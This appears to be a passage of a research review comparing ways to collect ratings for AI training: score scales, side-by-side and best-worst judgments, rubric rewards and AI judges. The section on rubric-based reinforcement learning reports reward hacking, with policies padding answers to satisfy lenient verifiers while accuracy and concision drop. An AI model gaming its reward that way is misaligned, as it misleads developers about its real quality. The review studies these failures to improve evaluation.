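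An anchored scale ties each range of scores to a fixed description. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested one on translations from four systems. It adapted WMT's existing procedure, in which raters mark errors and then give a score from 0 to 100. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues) introduced that procedure as a compromise between detailed error classification, which is slow and needs experts, and a single overall score, which is quick but less reliable. The new version allowed only multiples of 5 and described five ranges in terms of meaning, naturalness and how much correction the translation needed.

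Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 15.9 points on average with the old version and 13.4 with the new one. The new version also had clearer guidelines and a tutorial, so the descriptions may account for only part of the improvement. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the system rankings also became more stable, but their measure of stability fell slightly, from 0.964 to 0.962. With only four systems and a maximum of 1, the measure had little room to rise.

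The anchors may not help much with excellent translations, because a single description covers everything from 85 to 100. That suits a developer who only needs to know whether a translation is good enough. In one of its tasks, WMT (2026) counts a translation as error-free if it scores at least 85 and has no marked errors. A reward meant to improve translations that are already excellent would need separate descriptions within the 85 to 100 range.

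### Several outputs on one screen

In their main experiment, Zouhar and colleagues kept the 0 to 100 score but let raters see competing translations while scoring. Professional translators judged English-to-Japanese translations of 97 passages from 38 documents, which included news, social media posts and short videos. The translations came from ten systems, counting a human translator as one. Two duplicates brought the total to twelve, which divides evenly into screens of one, two, three or four translations.

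For each document, a translator judged all twelve versions in one layout, marking errors and then scoring each version. They could revise earlier scores. A second set of translators repeated the exercise. In the table, disagreement is the average difference in points between two scores for the same translation. Stability is the rank correlation between the system ranking based on part of the data and the ranking based on all of it.

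| Outputs per screen | Seconds per passage | Errors marked per passage | Disagreement between raters | Disagreement within a rater | Ranking stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

The researchers recommend showing three outputs per screen, which cut the time per passage by 31%. Some of the saving came from raters marking 21% fewer errors per passage, and the time per error also fell by 13%. The drop in errors marked is a little surprising, because the researchers expected that spotting a mistake in one translation would help raters find mistakes in the others.

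Disagreement between raters fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points, more than the margins of error would explain, but the gap between the best and worst systems' average scores also shrank, from 22.4 points when raters saw one output at a time to 18.7 when they saw three. Both fell by about a sixth, so raters disagreed about as much as before relative to the differences they were measuring. That fits the ranking stability, which barely changed. Individual translators didn't become more consistent either. Their disagreement with themselves rose clearly with two outputs and slightly, within the margin of error, with three.

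The best-supported benefit is therefore speed. Raters could judge about 145 passages in groups of three in the time it takes to judge 100 one at a time, and the extra judgments would improve discrimination even if individual judgments were no better at telling passages apart.

When raters scored three translations on one screen, the scores of two translations differed by 12.9 points on average, compared with 22.2 when translations were judged one at a time. Zouhar and colleagues interpret the smaller difference as a sign of greater consistency, but it could also mean that raters were reluctant to spread out their scores on one screen. Group-based training depends on whether raters rank the outputs in the same order, which the size of these differences doesn't measure.

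Showing outputs together also makes each output's score depend on the others shown. A translation scored about 0.5 points lower on average when a stronger one was on the screen, and up to 1.4 points lower by one measure. This hardly affects how systems rank against each other, because random grouping gives every system a similar mix of competitors. It could matter more for reward data collected over several months. If the policy keeps improving and raters see only its latest outputs, the same answer will appear beside stronger ones and may score lower.

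Reading load limits how many outputs raters can handle on one screen. When asked for their maximum, the translators gave numbers from two to four, and screens with four outputs took longer per passage than screens with three. The limit is probably lower for chatbot answers of several hundred words. WMT (2026) has adopted screens with three outputs for collecting its human scores.

Raters' comfort is a reason to limit the load on them, but it is weak evidence of how well their ratings discriminate. In *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), ten bilingual raters used a new annotation tool and an older one. They gave the new tool 8.3 out of 10 for speed and the older one 6.3, but they marked similar numbers of errors and separated the systems being rated about equally well with both.

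### Marking errors side by side

A rater who sees two translations separately may mark an error they share in only one of them, which creates a false difference between their scores. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* that showing raters both translations together often prevents this. When the same error appeared in both Chinese-to-English translations, professional translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw one translation at a time and 68% if they saw both. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%.

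The same three translators judged each item in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. The researchers had picked systems of similar quality, which makes this a good test of close calls. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for whether the first translation was better, worse or equal:

| Task | Chinese–English, all pairs | English–German, all pairs | Chinese–English, top two systems | English–German, top two systems |
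|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, one at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 | 0.156 | 0.115 |
| Errors, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 | 0.241 | 0.264 |
| Choice only, side by side | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.206 | 0.160 |

Marking errors side by side raised agreement in both languages for the top two systems, which matter most for training on good outputs. But each result comes from a single pair of systems. Elsewhere agreement sometimes failed to rise, staying at about 0.235 for Chinese-to-English systems whose translations were worded less alike and falling from 0.202 to 0.171 on the longest third of the Chinese passages. Song and colleagues acknowledge that neither side-by-side format significantly increased agreement among experts. The translators also marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, so they may have changed in the meantime.

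Seeing two translations together also made ties more common. For Chinese to English, they rose from 7% to 17% when translators marked errors, and to 19% when they only chose between the two. Some of the new ties probably replaced false differences, and a reward model can learn from them. But choosing without marking errors may hide small real differences. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing alone costs about a third less than marking errors in single translations, so it makes sense when a developer needs many rough judgments.

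The amount of text raters had to read was a problem here too. With the choice-only format, agreement for English to German fell from 0.314 on the shortest third of the passages to 0.165 on the longest third.

Another option is to have error marks reviewed after the first rater has finished. Slator reports that Google researchers had either the same rater or a second one correct an existing set of marks, which improved the marks without doubling the cost. This should help most with errors the first pass missed.

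### Choosing the best and the worst

Best-worst scaling shows raters several items and asks which is highest and which is lowest on some quality. With four items, the two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons and leave open only the one between the middle two. An item's score is:

score = share of times chosen as best − share of times chosen as worst

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point scale for judging how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Workers using the nine-point scale changed their score 37% of the time when they saw a term again. To measure reliability, the researchers repeatedly split the judgments in half and correlated the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the nine-point scale.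 Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many judgments.

However, raters read four terms for each best-worst judgment and one for each score. The 30% works out at three judgments per term, or twelve readings, compared with ten for the scale. Best-worst scaling therefore saves no time if raters spend most of their time reading, as they would with long answers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't compare how much effort the two methods took.

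For phrases such as "nothing wrong", which are positive despite containing a negative word, reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and only 0.17 with the rating scale. By the formula for averaging more raters, four times as many scores should raise 0.17 to about 0.45, so best-worst scaling keeps a clear advantage after allowing for the extra reading it requires. The same adjustment removes most of its advantage for the other kinds of phrase. Best-worst scaling may therefore be worth the extra reading when items are hard to place on a scale, but this group had only 83 phrases, and judging a phrase is far simpler than judging an essay.

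Researchers have since used the method on text from language models. *Sycophantic Praise* describes 718 judgments in which people picked the most and least intense praise from four sentences. But choosing the best item may be harder than choosing the worst. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), two pairs of people reached chance-corrected agreement of 0.62 and 0.65 on the worst item, but only 0.56 and 0.51 on the best. The researchers suspect their data caused this. If it also happened with AI outputs, the ratings would be least reliable about which output is best.

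### Scores and comparisons from the same experts

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts give scores and make comparisons, so that differences between people wouldn't be mistaken for differences between the two formats. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, composition and three other aspects. They scored every painting from 1 to 5, then compared half of the possible pairs in their category, with ties allowed.

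To compare the formats fairly, the researchers converted each expert's scores into preferences between the same pairs of paintings. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs based on their scores and 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.306 to 0.373.

The experts used the five-point scale very differently. One gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. Comparisons remove differences in how harshly people score, but the experts still differed in how often they declared ties, from 0% to 25.7% of the time. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the rest. The correlation between an individual expert's ranking and the panel's ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for scores. These ranges overlap, so a good rater giving scores can be more reliable than a weaker one making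 comparisons.

The comparisons produced better agreement but took about 108 hours of expert time, while the scores took about 7. One expert's comparisons, which took about 7 hours, produced rankings that correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's. Three experts' scores took about an hour and a half altogether and correlated at 0.910. Each correlation is with that format's own panel, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that comparisons discriminate better per hour. The paintings ranged from poor to good, which suits scores. Comparisons might be worth the extra time on a set of uniformly excellent paintings, where most scores would tie.

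The order of the tasks may also have favoured comparisons. Every expert scored the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break, when they had already seen them all.

Some qualities may not come in degrees. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), people struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, and the researchers switched to a yes-or-no question. If making sense in a conversation is such a quality, a developer who wants to improve replies that already make sense should ask raters about something else, such as how useful the replies are.

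### Fixing the level

Comparisons can show that one painting is better than another without showing whether either is any good. A set of masterpieces and a set of beginners' work could produce the same pattern of wins. Zhao and colleagues therefore used scores to fix the level. In each category, they looked for paintings near scores of 2, 3 and 4 on which the experts had agreed closely, and used these as anchors. They then calculated a latent quality q for every painting from the comparisons and converted it to the five-point scale:

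score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(a × q + b)))

The anchors determine a and b. Suppose one anchor painting has q = −1 and a score of 2, and another has q = 1 and a score of 4. Then a is about 1.1 and b is 0, and a painting with q = 2 gets 4.60. Raising q from 0 to 1 adds a full point, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 0.26. The conversion gives readable scores but brings back the ceiling that comparisons avoid, so a developer training a policy would do better to use q itself as the reward.

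Comparisons rank answers without measuring how good each one is, which matters most across prompts. Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't show how answers to different prompts compare. The best of four answers to a hard question may be worse than the worst of four answers to an easy one. Group-based training can still work, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the advantages. But a developer who wants to drop prompts that the policy has mastered, or to keep only answers good enough to imitate, needs scores that mean the same thing on every prompt.

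Researchers can collect both ratings and comparisons without having raters compare every pair. In *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli*, Satake, Nagano and colleagues (2023) had ten people rate the pleasantness of 15 sensations on the forearm, using a seven-point scale. Participants then compared sensations with equal ratings twice and those one point apart once. For pairs further apart, the researchers assumed that the higher-rated sensation would win. Participants made 54 comparisons each on average, whereas comparing every pair once would have taken 105.

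The final scores separated sensations that had started with equal ratings, and each person's final scores correlated with their original ratings above 0.8. The correlation was partly built in, because the original ratings determined most of the pairs. The researchers didn't repeat the procedure to check that the new distinctions were reliable.

The method saves fewer comparisons when the outputs come from a strong policy, because most of them would start with equal ratings and nearly every pair would still need to be compared. Rewording the scale to include several grades of praise would produce fewer ties.

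## Replacing the overall rating with criteria or AI judges

Human ratings are slow to collect in any format, so developers often use AI models for part of the rating. A model can check each output against a list of criteria, or it can act as a judge and give an overall verdict.

### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to a prompt, each with a weight for its importance. An AI model called the verifier decides whether an output meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

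reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A short rubric for the question about sleeping better might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | One-sentence answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a regular bedtime | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises against caffeine late in the day | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends a quiet, dark bedroom | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Both answers score 6 out of 6, so both get a reward of 1. If every answer in a training group gets a reward of 1, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A rubric can therefore saturate just as a five-star scale can.

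Adding a 2-point criterion for suggesting a visit to a clinician if the trouble persists would break the tie, giving the longer answer 8 out of 8 and the shorter one 6 out of 8. But whoever adds it has decided that the longer answer is better, and a user who wanted one line of advice might disagree.

### Breaking ties between excellent answers

Zhang and colleagues automated this kind of addition in *Chasing the Tail* because their theorem showed that errors among the best outputs do the most harm. They start with a pool of answers from strong models and a rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone. In each round, a verifier scores every answer in the pool against the current rubric. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric to reflect what distinguishes them, by adding, splitting, rewording or deleting criteria.

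One of their examples concerns a patient with eye pain, chills and double vision. Two answers both diagnosed a life-threatening blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20, losing points only for lacking a disclaimer. The refined rubric added 2 points for saying that the patient needs urgent imaging and 1 point for noting that other nerves may be affected. The first answer then scored 25 out of 27 and the second 22. As printed, the first answer doesn't mention the other nerves, so unless the paper shortened it, the verifier gave it that point by mistake. Without that point, the first answer would still have won by 24 to 22.

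To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 medical prompts. GPT-4.1 compared its answers to new prompts with those of a stronger version of the same model. They also tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians:

| Training reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
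| Ordinary reward model, trained on comparisons of the policy's outputs | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubrics refined on one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubrics refined on four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Rubrics refined on four pairs of great and diverse answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

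The good answers came from a smaller Gemini model, the great ones from a larger Gemini model, and the diverse ones from 16 leading models. The initial rubrics had a lower win rate than the ordinary reward model, so splitting quality into criteria was not enough. The improvement came from refining the rubrics on great answers. With 1,000 test prompts, the last gain, from 31.4% to 34.4%, could be chance, but the rise from 21.7% is too large to be chance.

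GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The researchers used one model for both so that a mismatch between two models' preferences wouldn't affect the comparison. But the win rates show only that policies trained with refined rubrics match GPT-4.1's preferences more closely, and people might rank the policies differently. The HealthBench results are more independent, though they also come from a rubric.

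The researchers also measured how often the rubrics gave a higher score to the answer that GPT-4.1 preferred. For pairs of strong answers, accuracy rose from 40.3% with the initial rubrics to 49.2% after refinement on four great pairs. They counted ties as errors, so accuracy below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. The increase is also weak evidence of better discrimination, because breaking ties at random in 18% of the pairs would have raised accuracy by the same 9 points. The policy's improvement suggests that refinement did more than break ties at random.

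### Rubrics that reward adding more

A policy can raise its rubric score without giving better answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues looked for this in medical and science training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), which shares three authors with *Chasing the Tail*. They checked the verifier's decisions against a panel of three stronger AI models.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. Early in medical training, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that the verifier had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. The verifier accepted answers that met only half of a criterion, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. With a stronger verifier, this rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

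Even an accurate verifier can't penalize important faults that the rubric omits. In the rubrics one study classified, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria about what to avoid, which required the verifier to check that a claim was true or that something was absent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given their weights, the first change added about 13 percentage points to the reward and the second subtracted about 0.2, so training put almost no pressure on the policy to avoid mistakes.

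With the rubric, the panel of AI models preferred the policy trained with the stronger verifier on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. No people compared the answers, and the researchers didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics to confirm the cause. Still, this reversal is strong evidence that the rubric left out qualities that affected the panel's judgments without it.

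This seems to conflict with *Chasing the Tail*, where win rates improved steadily under a judge without a rubric. The starting models may explain some of the difference, since Mahmoud and colleagues began with a model already trained to follow instructions, whose answers may have had less to gain from extra content. But the refinement loop could also make the imbalance worse. The most common change to the medical rubrics was to require explicit statements or justifications (16.7% of changes), while penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%. HealthBench might not reveal the problem, because 76.1% of its weight also rewards including something.

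Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't need another judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculated how much less probable those same answers were when the rubric was removed. This gap narrowed as the panel's scores rose and stopped narrowing around when those scores peaked. With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising well past that point.

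### Crowded scores from AI judges

Overall scores from AI judges can also cluster near the top of the scale. *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to score eight models' summaries of 445 contracts. The scores for avoiding invented facts could not rank the models, because their averages differed by at most 0.00225 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same was true on three public datasets, scored from 1 to 10, where every model averaged at least 9.97. The models may invent facts about equally rarely, in which case the task is saturated rather than the scale.

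The researchers' alternative is to list the main and supporting facts in the source and check which ones each summary keeps:

score = share of main facts kept × (1 − share of supporting facts kept)

The eight models' average scores on the contracts then differed by up to 0.34. But the formula creates some of this spread. Of two summaries that keep 80% of the main facts, one with 20% of the supporting facts scores 0.64 and one with 60% scores 0.32, though readers may not think the second is half as good. In a test on screenshots of software bugs, human-written summaries scored lower than summaries from seven of the eight models. The researchers did not check whether people prefer higher-scoring summaries, so the wider spread is not yet evidence of better discrimination.

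Studies of essay marking have found that AI models crowd their marks towards the middle of the scale. *ШІ не здатен адекватно оцінювати тексти, написані людиною*, a news report by Ukraine's 24 Канал, describes a Cambridge-led study in which three AI models marked 761 psychology essays from British universities. The models matched the human grade 35% to 65% of the time. They typically marked an essay that had earned 75 a few points lower, and one that had earned 50 a few points higher. They also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary.

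Some of this narrowing would occur with any second marker, because human marks contain errors. The essays with the highest marks are more likely to have had a generous marker, so another person would also tend to mark them lower. Comparing AI marks with a second person's would show whether the AI marks narrow more.

A small comparison in *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) suggests that AI ratings can be less spread out than people's. When two people and two AI models rated the relevance of 280 papers, the standard deviations were 0.76 and 0.69 for the people and 0.55 and 0.63 for the models. The paper calls this a 19% loss of discriminatory capacity, but a judge can use less of the scale and still rank the papers correctly. The low agreement between people and models is more worrying. After correction for chance, it was −0.008 and 0.172 for the two person-model pairs, compared with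 0.310 between the two people.

AI judges also do worse on items that people disagree about. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, five people rated each chatbot reply. When an AI judge used a scale of 1 to 5, its agreement with the most common human score was 0.63 when all five people agreed, 0.38 when three or four did, and 0.34 when only two did. For a yes-or-no judge, the figures were 0.93, 0.80 and 0.755. Some decline is inevitable, because a score that only two of five people chose is a poor guide to what another person would choose, so these figures can't show that AI judges miss differences people can see. But they do show that an AI judge's accuracy on clear cases overstates how well it will match people on close ones.

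### Why consistency is not accuracy

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three openly available models each judge the same items three times with the same instructions. On MT-Bench, where the judge prefers one conversation or declares a tie, the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. This means two of its runs agreed, on average, between 61% and 74% of the time. People in the small test with their own ChatGPT questions repeated 68% of their choices, which is within that range, though the tasks were different.

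Developers can remove this inconsistency by turning off the randomness in the judge's output, but that doesn't necessarily make its verdicts more accurate. In a test of factual errors in summaries, the most consistent model was 79.2% accurate without randomness and 79.4% accurate in a single run with it. A majority vote over three runs with randomness reached 80.6%, because some of the errors cancelled out.

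Newer AI judges can be more consistent. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared AI-written research proposals. They preferred opposite proposals in only 6.7% of cases, and AI and human judgments conflicted in 7.3% to 10.0%. Counting ties, AI and human judgments agreed exactly about 64% of the time, compared with 44% for the two human raters. This is good evidence that AI judges can be at least as consistent as people on a difficult task, although the human judgments covered only ten topics.

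But an AI judge can be consistently wrong. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reports a test in which ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays. It gave fairly similar marks when it re-marked an essay with the same instructions, but its marks predicted the human marks poorly. For one essay, the two marks differed by 40 points out of 100.

Agreement between AI models may also reflect tastes that people do not share. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 models to pick the most important sentences in 120 web documents, then compared their choices with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. After they subtracted the overlap expected from sentence position and length, the median agreement was 0.093 between two models and 0.040 between two readers. In a typical document,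 GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared about 8.7 of their 14 choices, and two readers shared about 4.1. No model agreed with readers clearly more than readers agreed with each other.

Some of the gap is unsurprising, because the models all had the same instructions while readers had their own reasons for highlighting. Choosing important sentences is also a different task from judging quality. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, using questions with known answers. The errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and a group of three people. AI judges can therefore agree largely because they make the same mistakes. If every pair of judges had a correlation of 0.60, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/0.60, or about 1.7, independent judges.

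### A preference for their own writing

AI judges may also favour text that resembles what they would write. The Irish Times' *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* (2026) describes simulated hiring for 24 jobs. AI recruiters were 23% to 60% more likely to shortlist candidates whose CVs were written by the same model than candidates whose CVs were written by humans. The AI-written CVs may have presented the candidates better, so this preference isn't necessarily bias.

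If AI judges have this bias, a judge closely related to the policy could reward it for sounding familiar. The bias would most affect comparisons between outputs of nearly equal quality, where even a slight preference for a familiar style could decide which one wins.

### AI help for human raters

Developers can also keep human raters and give them AI assistance. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by having people check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual errors. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for majority votes.

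People were still more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Using human votes for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the human raters search results and quoted evidence raised it further, to 91.3%. When raters also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. As raters gained experience, however, the evidence stopped helping and the more suggestive forms of assistance made them less accurate.

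Shi and colleagues had less success with AI assistance in a study of 416 raters and 3,957 questions about topics such as deception, bias and unsafe actions. Without help, the majority or most common answer from three people was right 62.5% of the time. Accuracy was 61.7% when Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, and 64.5% when Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in most of them.

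These small changes hid larger drops on the questions that each model got wrong by itself. On those questions, human accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's. Accuracy rose on the questions that the models got right. The researchers call these comparisons observational, so differences between the groups of raters may have contributed. But the pattern matters for any developer who wants human ratings to correct an AI judge, because raters who repeat the judge's mistakes can't correct them.

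Sonnet's lower-ranked suggestions often included the right answer, but raters seldom chose it. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one. Raters could not see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't simply following it. The reasons given for the wrong answers may have persuaded them.

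Choosing between human and AI answers after collecting both didn't work reliably either. A perfect method for choosing between Sonnet and unassisted people would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings, the best method in each case averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. Without a confidence score that tracks accuracy fairly well, like the one the DeepMind team had, a developer can't tell which answers to leave to people.

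Written critiques carry a similar risk of steering raters. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, an AI critic from 2024, outperformed individual people, but people using it did no better than the critic alone. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a tiny test in which four reviewers received the same AI critique of a research paper. They scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A test on one paper can't establish an effect, but if a shared critique does make scores more similar, agreement will rise even when raters are no better at judging quality.

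A developer can check for this by asking raters to record a preference before they see the critique and letting them revise it afterwards. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI advice. On pairs with a planted error, the developer could also count how often raters switched to the right choice after reading the critique and how often they switched away from it.
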